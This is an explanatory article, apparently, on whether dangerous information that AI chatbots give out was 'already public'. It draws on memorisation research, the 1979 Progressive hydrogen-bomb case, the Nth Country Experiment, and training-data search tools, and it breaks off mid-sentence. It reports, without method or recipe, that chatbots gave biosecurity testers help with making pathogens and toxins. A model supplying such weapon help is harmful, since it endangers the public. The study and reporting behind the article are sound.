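# Whether Dangerous AI Knowledge and Capabilities Are Already Public

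## Why does it matter whether dangerous knowledge was already public?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from large amounts of text. Some of that text covers subjects that could help someone do serious harm, such as pathogens, toxins or software flaws. When a model gives a dangerous answer, its developer sometimes replies that the information was already public, so the model added little or nothing. Although this reply is about where the information came from, people also use it to decide whether a company should release a model, what a chatbot should refuse, and who is responsible when someone gets hurt.

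Sceptics and companies both made this reply in The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), an April report on more than a dozen chatbot conversations that biosecurity experts had shared with the newspaper. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company had hired to test an unreleased model, said the model explained how to make a known pathogen resist treatment and proposed a way to release it. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, shared chats with ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, one of which contained a recipe for a novel toxin. A third scientist, who asked for anonymity, received 8,000 words of instructions for making a virus that once caused a pandemic. He thought the instructions were not entirely accurate but could still help someone with bad intentions.

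News reports differ on how the companies responded. SFist, a San Francisco news site, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all said the outputs reflected publicly available information. *Bots de IA le explicaron a científicos cómo fabricar armas biológicas*, La Nación's abridged Spanish translation of the Times article, attributes that argument to unnamed sceptics and reports only that the companies said the chats lacked the detail needed to cause harm. The full English text matches La Nación on both points but includes two narrower statements that the translation omits. A Google spokesperson said the company's biologists had judged Esvelt's Gemini chats to contain public and harmless information. An OpenAI spokesperson said that a physician whom police in Gujarat had arrested on suspicion of preparing a toxin attack had, according to public reports, sought information already accessible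 online. Anthropic's Alexandra Sanderford instead said that plausible text is a long way from what someone would need in order to act. SFist is therefore wrong about Anthropic, at least according to the Times' text, and it presents two remarks about particular cases as a general position.

OpenAI had used the argument earlier the same month, when it responded to a criminal investigation by Florida's attorney general into ChatGPT's part in the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Company spokesperson Kate Waters said in a statement printed by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the chatbot had given factual answers "that could be found broadly across public sources on the internet".

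"It was public" and "it was not detailed enough" are separate defences, and one can be valid when the other is not. Only the first applies to a complete protocol from a journal, which is public and detailed, while only the second may apply to a vague suggestion for a new weapon, which may be neither. If the toxin in Esvelt's chat really was novel, nobody could defend that answer as already public, and Anthropic did not try to.

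### How a language model learns from text

A developer gathers the training data, or corpus, and splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model is a long series of calculations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. A training program feeds in a passage, and the model calculates a probability for every token that might come next. The program then calculates how to change each weight to make the actual next token more probable, and changes them all slightly. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. A later stage, post-training, adjusts the weights again so that the model follows instructions, holds a conversation and declines some requests.

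Training changes the weights only in ways that improve the model's predictions, and it has no separate step for storing documents. Many things can improve predictions. Completing "water boils at" takes a fact, while completing an unfamiliar sum takes something closer to the ability to add. After training, the developer keeps the corpus and the chatbot runs on the weights alone, unless it also has a search tool. In that case, it may be passing on a web page it has just retrieved.

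A model's weights also have too little room to store all its training documents. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so a model can improve its predictions only by storing the strings. The amount stored grew with the size of the dataset and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). At that rate, a recent model they mention, with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training data, could hold about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens. This is an extrapolation, since the largest models they trained had 1.5 billion weights. The 3.6 figure is also not universal. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per weight on a task with random labels, which would leave even less room. Morris and colleagues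 found that on ordinary text, models store particulars until their capacity runs out, then begin to replace them with patterns that hold across many texts.

Models memorise some books far more than the average. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes reconstructing a heavily memorised book from a single opening passage, using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting long, nearly word-for-word parts of copyrighted books from four commercial models. OpenAI's description of its models as "learning machines, not databases" is fair for most pages of the corpus but misleading for some well-known books.

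Courts in copyright cases have split over whether a model's weights contain the works it learned from. The Munich Regional Court ruled in November 2025 that song lyrics memorised in a model count as reproductions (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). According to CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, the judges thought it irrelevant that the lyrics were stored only as probability values spread across many weights. Days earlier, according to The Decoder, the High Court in London had held that an image model's weights do not contain the works it learned from.

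### Four claims in one sentence

"It was already public" can mean any of the following:

1. The text is public somewhere, apart from the model's own answer.
2. The text was in the training data.
3. The model can produce the content.
4. The model's output is itself public.

Information can be public without being in a model's training data or outputs. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses the harmless example that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Suppose a fan posts a scan of a handbill from that night on a website that the developer's filters exclude. The handbill is public, but it was never in the training data, the model cannot reproduce it, and no output about it exists. The same could realistically happen with dangerous material, because OpenAI says in its privacy material that it excludes websites known for harmful content.

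Next, suppose that a former roadie describes the evening in a private chat and the company later trains on that chat. His story is now in the training data but still isn't public, and the model may well be unable to repeat it. Real training data also comes from nonpublic sources. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists material from partners, users and human trainers, as well as synthetic data and publicly available data. So the fact that a model learned something in training doesn't imply that the public could have learned it too.

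Suppose a user asks how many days passed between the gig and her own wedding. No web page or training document contains the number, but the model can work it out, and at first the answer exists only in her private chat. She then posts it on her blog, and the developer replaces the model with one that gets the calculation wrong. The answer is now public, although no earlier text stated it and the current model cannot produce it. Someone could then truthfully say that the number is available online, even though it is there because a model worked it out.

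Calderon and colleagues tested how often models store a fact but fail to recall it. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, gave each model the original passage up to the point where the answer appears, and checked whether it could complete the sentence. They then asked about the same fact in other words and in the reverse direction (which band first played at the Boardwalk, instead of where Oasis first played). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could reproduce 95 to 98% of the facts in their original setting, but without intermediate reasoning they failed to answer reliably on 25 to 33%. When models could reason before answering, they recalled 40 to 65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly. The test covered only short encyclopaedia facts, and the researchers presumed that Wikipedia was in the training data because they could not inspect it. Still, a wrong answer today is weak evidence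 that a model lacks the knowledge, since it may answer correctly with another wording or more reasoning.

Google's statement about the Gemini chats supports only the claim that the information is public somewhere, which may be true. It does not show that the model took the information from those sources, or that the person asking would have found them.

### Information, technique and capability

The word "knowledge" covers several things a model might supply, and the defence that it was already public fits some of them better than others. Information is a statement, such as where a band first played. A technique is a procedure, such as the steps for tracing a band's early concerts through old newspaper listings. A capability is something a system can do, such as answering such questions about thousands of bands, including ones nobody has asked before.

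Whether information was already public is a fairly clear question, because someone can look for the statement. A technique is harder to check, because its steps may be in separate documents and the valuable part may be their order or the missing details. A capability becomes public only when people get access to a system that has it. Time's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported in April 2025 on a virology troubleshooting test in which virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% in their own specialities and OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. Every fact behind those answers might be in print, but the documents don't contain the ability to look at a stranger's failed experiment and suggest what went wrong.

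In September 2026, Anthropic drew a comparison between its older and current models that supports the same point. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company said its older models had been unable to give meaningful help with dangerous biological research when it evaluated them the year before, and that its current ones were better at complex scientific work. The published literature on pathogens can hardly have changed that much in a year.

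Much of the April dispute comes from this mismatch. Google and OpenAI were defending information, while Relman had been alarmed by something closer to a capability, a chatbot "answering questions that I hadn’t thought to ask". The sceptics also have an argument that does not depend on what is public. They hold that making a virus takes years of hands-on practice, and high scores on written questions do not refute that. The Times cites research, including an industry-backed study, in which chatbots helped novices with certain laboratory skills but not much with the whole range of tasks.

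### Why public information can still be hazardous

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. It classifies these hazards partly by the kind of information shared. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard can arise without such details, because a well-prepared developer may need only the general idea, or the knowledge that something is possible, to work out the rest.

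His attention hazard bears most directly on the defence. Drawing attention to an especially potent idea can raise the risk even when the idea is already in the open literature, because an adversary would otherwise have to search for it among countless ways of doing harm. One of Esvelt's chats fits this description closely. Gemini gave him a short list of pathogens that could damage an industry, with an estimate of the cost of each. Even if all the names were in textbooks, the ranking would save a reader work.

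Bostrom catalogued the ways information can do harm, but he expressly declined to estimate how common or serious those harms are, or to weigh them against the benefits of openness. The existence of attention hazards therefore does not show that any given answer was dangerous. His definition covers only true information, so a protocol with errors, like the 8,000-word one, is partly an information hazard and partly a false lead, and it takes an expert to tell which part is which. Bostrom also warned against clumsy secrecy, because an adversary may infer from an attempt to hide an idea that it is worth having.

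### Decisions that turn on the answer

When a company releases a model, it is useful to ask what the model adds for a given kind of user. *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, a tool for automating everyday tasks, with a warning that it might help novices create biological threats. If novices could do just as well with public sources, the launch would change little. Trials that compare people using a model with people using only the internet try to measure this difference. Companies also revise their risk ratings. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation, OpenAI flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 and lowered the rating that autumn. Misjudging the risk is harder to correct with an open-weight model,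 because the developer cannot recall the copies.

Refusals can harm legitimate users. If an answer is in any textbook, refusing to give it annoys a student and barely slows an attacker. The Decoder reports that OpenAI executives told staff the models should not refuse too often, for fear of blocking health researchers. But knowing that information is in a textbook helps little with the cases Anthropic described in September. In one, a scientist wanted help with a grant application for experiments that would make a virus more harmful, apparently at a military research institute. Such work can lead to vaccines, but Anthropic could not establish the purpose and banned the accounts involved. It based the decision on who was asking and why, and hardly at all on whether the underlying biology was already published.

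People who publish findings about models face a similar choice. The Times left out the name of Relman's pathogen at his request, although it describes the pathogen as infamous, and some of Esvelt's chats contained information he thought too dangerous to share. By Bostrom's reasoning, withholding this material makes sense even if every fact in the transcripts is public. But it also makes the companies' defence hard to check, because outsiders cannot search the literature for information they haven't seen.

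The question also arises in law. Fortune (2026) reports that Florida prosecutors have reviewed chat logs to determine whether ChatGPT aided or abetted the gunman. The widow of one of the two people killed has sued OpenAI, which, according to PBS, denies any wrongdoing. In its response to the criminal inquiry, OpenAI assumes that whoever supplies an answer is less responsible for it if the information came from public sources. California's law on advanced models includes an exclusion for public information. Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions*, another summary of the Journal's investigation, notes that no US law requires AI companies to restrict or disclose queries aimed at developing weapons.

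## When does dangerous information count as public?

When Google's spokesperson said that a Gemini chat contained public information, the statement could have meant that the facts were in print somewhere, or that anyone who wanted them could have had them by the evening. A lot of dangerous information lies between the two. Five grades of publicity help to place it:

1. Published: a text that states the information exists somewhere the public may read it.
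2. Findable: someone who knows what they want to do, but doesn't know which title, author or technical term to look for, could reach the text with ordinary effort.
3. Assembled: one text holds all the necessary parts in order.
4. Recognisable: a reader can tell the correct version from the wrong ones in circulation.
5. Usable: a reader can act on the text without tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down.

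Information does not always pass through these stages in order. A complete manual may sit in an archive that nobody searches, and a method in every textbook may be too hard for anyone who hasn't practised it. Only "published" can be judged without knowing who the reader is, because a specialist may recognise information that a newcomer would never find.

### The hydrogen bomb article

All five grades came up in 1979, when the US government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a left-leaning monthly, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, was a freelancer and former air force officer with a few undergraduate science courses and no security clearance. He spent six months reading, interviewing Department of Energy officials, visiting weapons plants and museums, and going through the Congressional Record. This account of his research comes from *Born Secret*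 (1981), by DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, four scientists at Argonne National Laboratory who later advised the magazine. His editors wanted to show that official secrecy kept the American public ignorant and did little to stop foreign governments.

The editors asked the Department of Energy to check the article's technical details. The department replied that much of the article was Restricted Data, a category in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 that covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons unless the government has declassified it. Goodale explained in *'Born Classified'* (1979), a New York Law Journal column, that under this theory the government did not have to show that anyone had classified or leaked the information. Something a private citizen worked out from library books could be secret from the moment he thought of it. The magazine turned down an offer to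 help rewrite the disputed passages, and the government sued on 8 March.

*The Progressive*'s lawyers used much the same defence that AI companies use now. They argued that the article contained only public-domain data, "readily available to any diligent seeker". Theodore Postol, an Argonne scientist, swore that any competent physicist could derive the article's contents from an encyclopedia entry. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate in physics, swore on the government's behalf that the public literature did not reveal the design concepts. An affidavit reproduced in *The United States vs. The Progressive* located the basic conceptual secret in just eleven lines of the manuscript.

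Judge Robert Warren sided with the government in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* on 26 March 1979. He found concepts in Morland's article that he could not find in the public realm. He also held that the defence would fall short even where the facts were public, because Morland had needed enough expertise to tell relevant information from irrelevant, and had to ask the right questions or guess correctly. He gave the example of the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in Life magazine, which hardly any of the magazine's other readers could have done.

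Warren did not think the article would let anyone build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, since that takes a large industrial base and many skilled people. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner by avoiding blind alleys. He noted that in the late 1930s French physicists had left an apparently elementary step out of their account of the chain reaction, and no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would damage press freedom, but wrongly allowing publication could help cause a nuclear war, which nobody could reverse. He issued the injunction, although he knew of no earlier order of its kind against an American publication.

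Weeks later, the defence produced evidence that looked decisive. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union had found a government report about weapons development on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. The government had declassified this report and a second one by mistake, and the defence said both had been available for several years. Both sides agreed that one of the reports revealed all three concepts that the government had called the essential secret of the bomb.

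In June, Warren refused to lift the injunction. He ruled that declassifying the reports by mistake had not put them in the public domain, although he admitted that he could not tell whether foreign scientists or intelligence agents had read them. The defence also relied on articles in the Milwaukee Sentinel and a magazine called Fusion that hinted at the concept Warren considered most secret. He found these articles too vague and speculative to count as disclosure.

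The case ended without a ruling from a higher court. Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, had described his own design in a letter to a senator. He had never seen Morland's article, and his design was not as good. A Wisconsin newspaper, the Madison Press Connection, printed the letter on 16 September. The government then abandoned its efforts, and the magazine published Morland's article in November, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, a university encyclopedia entry.

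### Published and findable

The Los Alamos reports are a hard case for the lowest grade because "published" can mean either that a document is legally public or that people have in fact been able to get it. Warren was ruling on legal status, and a rule that a clerk's error does not declassify a document makes some sense. But anyone who had copied the reports while they were on the shelf still had the copy after he ruled. To estimate how much danger a further disclosure adds, one needs to know whether people could already get the information, whatever its legal status.

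A reporter's trip to the library is harder to interpret. Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, told MPR (1979), a public radio network, that the Sentinel had sent a reporter named Joe Manning into two public libraries. Manning's articles appeared about five weeks after the injunction. They suggest that a newcomer could find the material after a hint, but they are weak evidence that one could have found it without a hint. The whole country had already heard through the lawsuit that there was a secret and that a man with little scientific training had worked it out from open sources. Morland had started without that advantage.

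Patent courts have had to decide when information counts as public, because nobody can patent what was already available to the public. In *In re Hall* (1986), the US appeals court for patent cases held that a single doctoral thesis in a German university library counted as available because the library had catalogued it. In *In re Cronyn* (1989), the same court held that three undergraduate theses did not count because the college had indexed them only by the students' names. Visitors could read them but could not search for them by subject.

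In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that the FBI could refuse to give journalists a man's criminal record under the Freedom of Information Act, even though they wanted only matters of public record. A determined person could in principle have gathered the same information from courthouses and police stations around the country. The Court called the protection that comes from records being scattered "practical obscurity", and reasoned that a single computerised summary would destroy it.

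On that reasoning, a dangerous recipe whose steps were spread over old journals, theses and manuals would be only partly public, and a document or chatbot answer that brought them together would be a new disclosure. But the analogy is limited, because the case was about privacy and what the government must hand over. The Court did not hold that the government could stop a journalist from printing the same records after collecting them in person. Practical obscurity also fades over time. A thesis that took a week's travel to read in 1989 may now appear on the first page of search results.

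### Assembled, or only implied

Morland's article put together pieces that, according to the defence, were all in print. In other cases, the pieces are in print but nobody has noticed that they belong together. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, called this "undiscovered public knowledge" in 1986. In his example, one group of medical papers reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold causes the blood vessels of the fingers to close up, tend to have thicker blood and stickier platelets. Another group reported that fish oil makes blood thinner and platelets less sticky. The two groups hardly cited each other, and Swanson could find no paper suggesting that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, so he suggested it himself, from his reading alone. In 1989, a small controlled trial found that fish oil helped patients with Raynaud's, except those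 in whom another illness had caused it.

If two literatures implied a dangerous finding in this way, all of its premises would be published, but not the finding itself. A model that had learned from both literatures could combine them without any person making the connection. A company that checked a chatbot's answer against the literature would then find a source for every sentence except the one stating the dangerous finding. But an implied finding may also be false. Swanson had only a hypothesis until someone tested it, and the test partly contradicted it.

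### Recognisable as correct

In February 1979, before the government knew about Morland's article, the magazine asked DeVolpi and his three colleagues to review a draft. The four knew a good deal of nuclear physics, but nothing secret about hydrogen bombs. They found serious technical errors and some plausible ideas that were new to them. Although Morland had brought the information together in one article, they agreed that they could not tell how closely his diagrams matched a real weapon, or what was missing.

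The government then sued to suppress the article. The lawsuit and the sworn statements officials filed to justify it publicly confirmed that Morland had been broadly right. In April, scientists at Argonne wrote to a senator to complain that this confirmation was a leak, since nobody could have deduced it from unclassified information. The Department of Energy responded by classifying their letter. The version of the article that Warren had called accurate still contained mistakes, which Morland corrected in print a month after it appeared, with the help of information he had picked up during the case.

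A speaker's authority can confirm published information, as a lawsuit can. Warren quoted an appeals court's view that a statement by an official in a position to know differs from rumours in print. The question came up again in 2015 over a memoir by Kenneth Ford, a physicist who had worked on the hydrogen bomb in the early 1950s. beSpacific's *New Memoir by Participant in U.S. H-Bomb Program Sheds Light* (2015) reports that Ford said all his technical information came from public sources, while government reviewers said the book contained Restricted Data. *News and Notes* (2015), a post on the nuclear secrecy blog Redactions, distinguishes Ford from Morland because Ford had held a clearance and signed agreements that governed what he could publish. Ford's work on the bomb also matters in practice, because readers learn which of several published guesses to believe when someone with that experience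 repeats one.

### Usable without experience

In 1964, fifteen years before Morland's article, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon from unclassified literature alone. The laboratory was trying to measure how much someone could accomplish with open sources. It called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the next unspecified country that might want the bomb. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

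The rules limited the physicists to public information. They could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, because they might have learned from an expert's raised eyebrow that an idea was right, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents. Laboratory staff who ran tests for them could use only techniques from the open literature, according to the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, as Livermore was then called. The laboratory also excluded engineering and fabrication. In its summary report, it named two major problems for a country that wanted a few weapons, making the nuclear material and designing the device, and the experiment dealt only with design.

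Dobson and Selden finished in December 1966, after three person-years of work. Accounts differ on whether their weapon would have exploded as planned. Officials called the experiment a success, and James Frank, a senior Livermore designer, told the pair that the result would have been "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". But Wellerstein, in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, a 2012 post, points to a critique by two Livermore scientists in the experiment's summary report. Their detailed calculations disagreed with the young physicists' figures, and they thought confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. Wellerstein concludes that there is no evidence the design worked, and writes that nothing in the report implied that anyone but its designers expected it to. Documents that the Archive released in 2025 suggest that others did, since they show Frank telling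 officials that the experiment had succeeded. But government reviewers removed nearly all the technical detail, so outsiders can't check his claim.

Either way, the physicists heard Frank's verdict only after their last briefing, so after three years with the open literature they had a design that they believed in but could not check. When an official asked whether any three physicists could have done as well, Frank thought not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also had access to Livermore's computers and knew from the start that an atomic bomb was possible, which the scientists of the 1940s had not known.

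Frank doubted that even a stolen set of blueprints would convey much more than basic facts. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi developed this idea in 1995 in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. Drawing on interviews with weapons designers, they argued that the work depends on judgement acquired over years alongside experienced colleagues, and that this skill could die out if everyone stopped designing weapons, even if the books survived. They noted that Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and the Soviet Union, whose spies had sent home details of the American design, each still needed years to build a first bomb. These delays suggest that tacit knowledge mattered, but they don't isolate its effect, because much of the time went into producing plutonium, which would have been slow however skilled the designers were.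 It is also uncertain how much the need for tacit knowledge hinders the development of other weapons. The virology test on which OpenAI's o3 outscored specialists asked about laboratory troubleshooting, so at least some of what scientists used to learn from colleagues in the lab can be put into words.

In patent law, an earlier document defeats a claim to novelty only if it is enabling, which means that a person of ordinary skill in the field could make the invention from it without undue experimentation. Nobody needs to have made it. By this rule, a weapon recipe printed without a crucial step would not count as public, so a chatbot that supplied the step could not be defended on the grounds that the recipe was already in print. A recipe that works would count as public even if only professionals could follow it. That standard suits patents, which are written for professionals, but it misses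 the case that worries biosecurity experts most, in which a chatbot explains a specialist's recipe to a non-specialist.

Patent law also distinguishes information that is in one place from information that is merely implied. An examiner must find all of an invention in a single earlier document to show that it is not new, but may combine several documents to show that it is obvious, if a skilled person would have had a reason to combine them. Swanson's suggestion would have passed the novelty test easily. Whether it was obvious would have depended on whether anyone in 1986 had a reason to read about fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome together.

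### Counting bomb manuals

The US Justice Department ran a much quicker test after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, when Congress asked the attorney general to study how easily the public could get instructions for making bombs and weapons of mass destruction. The U.S. Department of Justice (1997) reported that a brief search of the Library of Congress's holdings had found at least 50 publications substantially devoted to the subject. An FBI unit had another 48 or so underground publications, all easy to buy. A member of the study committee found one website with more than 110 texts that any visitor could open and print. The department concluded that anyone interested could easily obtain detailed instructions.

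For ordinary explosives, these counts are good evidence that instructions were published, findable and assembled, but they do not measure whether the instructions were correct. The report quotes a 1996 complaint from someone in an online discussion group who said he had followed a posted recipe and nearly blown his arms off. The conclusion also covers weapons of mass destruction, for which the evidence is much thinner. The department said only that the publications on nuclear weapons claimed to provide some of the fundamentals, which is much less than instructions for making a weapon.

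The committee then looked at whether criminals had used such material. Investigators had found that several bombers had manuals, which the department called circumstantial evidence that the bombers had used them. In a Kansas case, the suspect admitted copying a bomb described in a general-interest magazine's account of a murder investigation. A search for bomb manuals would not have found that article, so a count of titles can understate or overstate what is available.

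### The case for the simple test

There is a strong case for the simplest rule, that published means public. Anyone can apply it by producing the text, without estimating how skilled a reader is or how long a search would take, and a writer can know before publishing whether she is safe. Without such a rule, Warren had to choose between eminent physicists who contradicted one another, and he admitted that wise and patriotic people could disagree completely. Morland and his editors could not attend some of the hearings unless they accepted security clearances, which would have restricted what they could print. If combining public facts can create a secret, textbooks and investigative articles become riskier to publish as they get better. Officials may also use secrecy to avoid debate. DeVolpi and colleagues argue that secrecy kept Americans from discussing the original decision to develop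 the hydrogen bomb, while Soviet scientists worked out for themselves that such a weapon might be possible.

These are good reasons to use the simple test when deciding whom the state may stop or punish for publishing. But the AI companies' defence uses it to measure how much an answer helps the person who receives it. That requires measuring the searching, checking and practice a reader needs to get a result, all of which the simple test ignores. Taylor's calculation came from a published photograph, but it was still very useful to anyone who could not do it themselves.

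The law can also protect publication without treating every use of published information as harmless. The Justice Department concluded that the government generally may not punish people for spreading truthful information that they obtained lawfully, even if it is dangerous. But it thought Congress could punish people who share bomb-making instructions intending to help a crime, or knowing that the recipient plans one. Congress later passed a law along these lines, as the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) explains. Liability under it depends on what the person sharing the information intends or knows, so someone who knowingly gives instructions to a would-be bomber can be liable even if they came from a library book.

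A company deciding what its chatbot should answer is in a different position again, because information the chatbot refuses to give is still available in its published source. Supporters of the simple test can fairly reply that this matters less as people stop consulting those sources directly. If most people eventually look things up through a few companies' models, those companies' refusals could make published information obscure in practice, and no judge would hear the arguments for access.

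## How can one tell whether a text was in the training data?

When a company says that its model only repeated public information, people tend to assume that the model learned it from a public document. Checking this means finding out whether the document was in the training data. For a few models, including the OLMo models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, the developer has published the whole training corpus, so anyone can search it. Most developers keep their corpora secret, so outsiders have to infer their contents from how the models behave.

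### Searching an open corpus

Reading several trillion tokens for every query would take far too long, so search tools prepare an index in advance. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built theirs around a suffix array, which lists every position in a text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. The word "banana" has six positions, which sort like this:

1. a (starting at the 6th letter)
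2. ana (4th)
3. anana (2nd)
4. banana (1st)
5. na (5th)
6. nana (3rd)

The suffix array is the list of positions: 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3. Sorting has put the entries that begin with "ana" next to each other, in second and third place, so to count them a program only has to find where that block starts and ends. It looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain what it is looking for, and repeats, much as people look up a word in a paper dictionary. For a list of five trillion entries, about 43 halvings are enough.

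Infini-gram's index works in the same way, with tokens instead of letters. Each token takes two bytes and each entry in the suffix array takes five, so the index needs seven bytes per token. Liu and colleagues indexed four open corpora with a total of 5 trillion tokens. One of them, RedPajama, has 1.4 trillion tokens. A single machine built its index in about two days, and infini-gram can count how often a phrase appears in the corpus in less than 20 milliseconds on average.

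A match proves that the words are in the corpus, but the document they came from may still be missing, because short phrases appear in many documents. Liu and colleagues tested this with documents they had kept out of an index of 360 billion tokens. For more than 90% of the tokens in those documents, at least the four preceding tokens appeared in the same order somewhere in the index. The median match was six tokens long. Anyone checking a model's answer therefore has to look for much longer matches, or for very unusual words.

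### How OLMoTrace traces an answer

OLMoTrace, a tool on the Allen Institute's public chat site, runs this kind of search on whole answers. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool's five steps.

The program first finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data and is not part of a longer match. A stretch cannot run past the end of a sentence or begin partway through a word. Trying every beginning and end would be slow, so the program starts at each token and looks up the rest of the answer. The corpus almost never contains all of that text, but the search still ends at the place in the sorted list where it would have been. One of the two entries next to that place shares the longest opening with the text being looked up. A single lookup therefore finds the longest match from that token, and the program can run the lookups for all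 the tokens at once.

Most of these matches are stock phrases, so the second step keeps only the distinctive ones. For each match, the program multiplies together the frequencies of its tokens in the training data. Long matches and rare words give small products, and the program keeps the matches with the smallest products, one for every 20 tokens in the answer. The developers also tried keeping the longest matches, but that retrieved less relevant documents.

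In the third step, the program retrieves up to ten documents for each match, choosing at random if there are more. It then merges overlapping matches and excerpts from the same document. Finally, it ranks the documents using the user's question and the model's answer together as the search query. The ranking uses BM25, a standard search formula that gives higher scores to documents containing the query's rarer words.

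For the largest OLMo 2 model, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, from every stage of training. In a test on 98 conversations with answers averaging 458 tokens, the first three steps of each search took an average of 4.46 seconds. GPT-4o, which mostly agreed with a human rater, gave the top document an average relevance score of 1.82 out of 3.

In one demonstration, the model wrote that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and OLMoTrace found the same words in several training documents. The model may have learned the fact from any of these documents, or from others that worded it differently. The developers warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the answer or as evidence that it is true. Someone who only wants to know whether the text was in the training data doesn't need to know which document had the most influence, but they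 should still read the matches in context, where the same words can mean something else.

### Texts that match in meaning

An exact search misses text that has been reworded or translated. A search for "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk" would not find "the Boardwalk hosted the band's debut" or a German translation. A model that learns from images could learn the venue from a photographed handbill, but a text index would contain the words only if somebody had transcribed them. Two computer programs can do the same job but share almost no lines because they use different variable names and a different order.

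Developers score their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. They try to remove those questions from the training data first, usually by searching for shared strings of words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, a later model in the OLMo series, for semantic duplicates that such searches miss. They define these as training items that would teach a model enough to solve a test question even though the wording is different. One programming question is to write a program that flattens a nested list (turns a list of lists into one plain list). The benchmark's solution keeps track of the items still to unpack, while a training document solves the same problem with a function that calls itself.

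The researchers converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They compared every test question with a 1% sample of the main training text and with all the post-training data, about 260 gigabytes in total. A language model then judged whether the closest matches were duplicates. Every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems in CodeForces, which come from programming competitions. The researchers then applied developers' usual filters to the pairs of problems and duplicates. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the pairs. Together, the filters removed 11% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs.

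The result for MBPP is less surprising than it sounds, because many people have written code to flatten a list, whereas a specialised laboratory procedure may have no duplicates. The figures also depend on a judge that makes mistakes. The researchers checked its work by hand and found that it had wrongly counted up to 5.5% of unrelated pairs as duplicates. They were examining up to 100 candidates per problem from each of five datasets, so errors at that rate could have given almost every problem a false duplicate. They therefore had a stronger model recheck the pairs the judge had flagged. The judge also missed some real duplicates, and the researchers searched only a small part of the corpus, so they consider their figures lower bounds.

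Semantic duplicates can also affect a model's abilities. Spiesberger and colleagues found that they made up about 4 in 10,000 training items. After further training on data with the same share of artificial duplicates, models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, even on questions that had no duplicates in the data.

*SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a faster tool for this kind of search, which can find inexact matches in corpora of trillions of tokens. The paper lists 36 cases in which only the inexact search flagged a benchmark question as being in the training data, and gives the result of checking each by hand. In one case, the matching text explained the difference between direct and alternating current. Until such searches are routine, a search of an open corpus that finds nothing shows only that those exact words are absent.

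### Inferring membership from a model's predictions

With a secret corpus, an outsider can only test the model. Membership inference is a family of statistical tests for whether a given text was in a model's training data. The tests rely on the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts a passage. If the model gives the actual next token a probability of p, the loss on that token is −log p, which is zero when the model is certain of the right token and grows as the probability falls. The loss on a passage x of n tokens is the average:

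L(x) = −(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(xₙ)]

Each probability takes into account the tokens that come before it. Training reduces the loss on the training data, so a low loss suggests that the model has seen the passage. But a model also has a low loss on text that is easy to predict, such as a standard legal notice. For this reason, many tests compare the target model, the one under suspicion, with a reference model that has not seen the passage:

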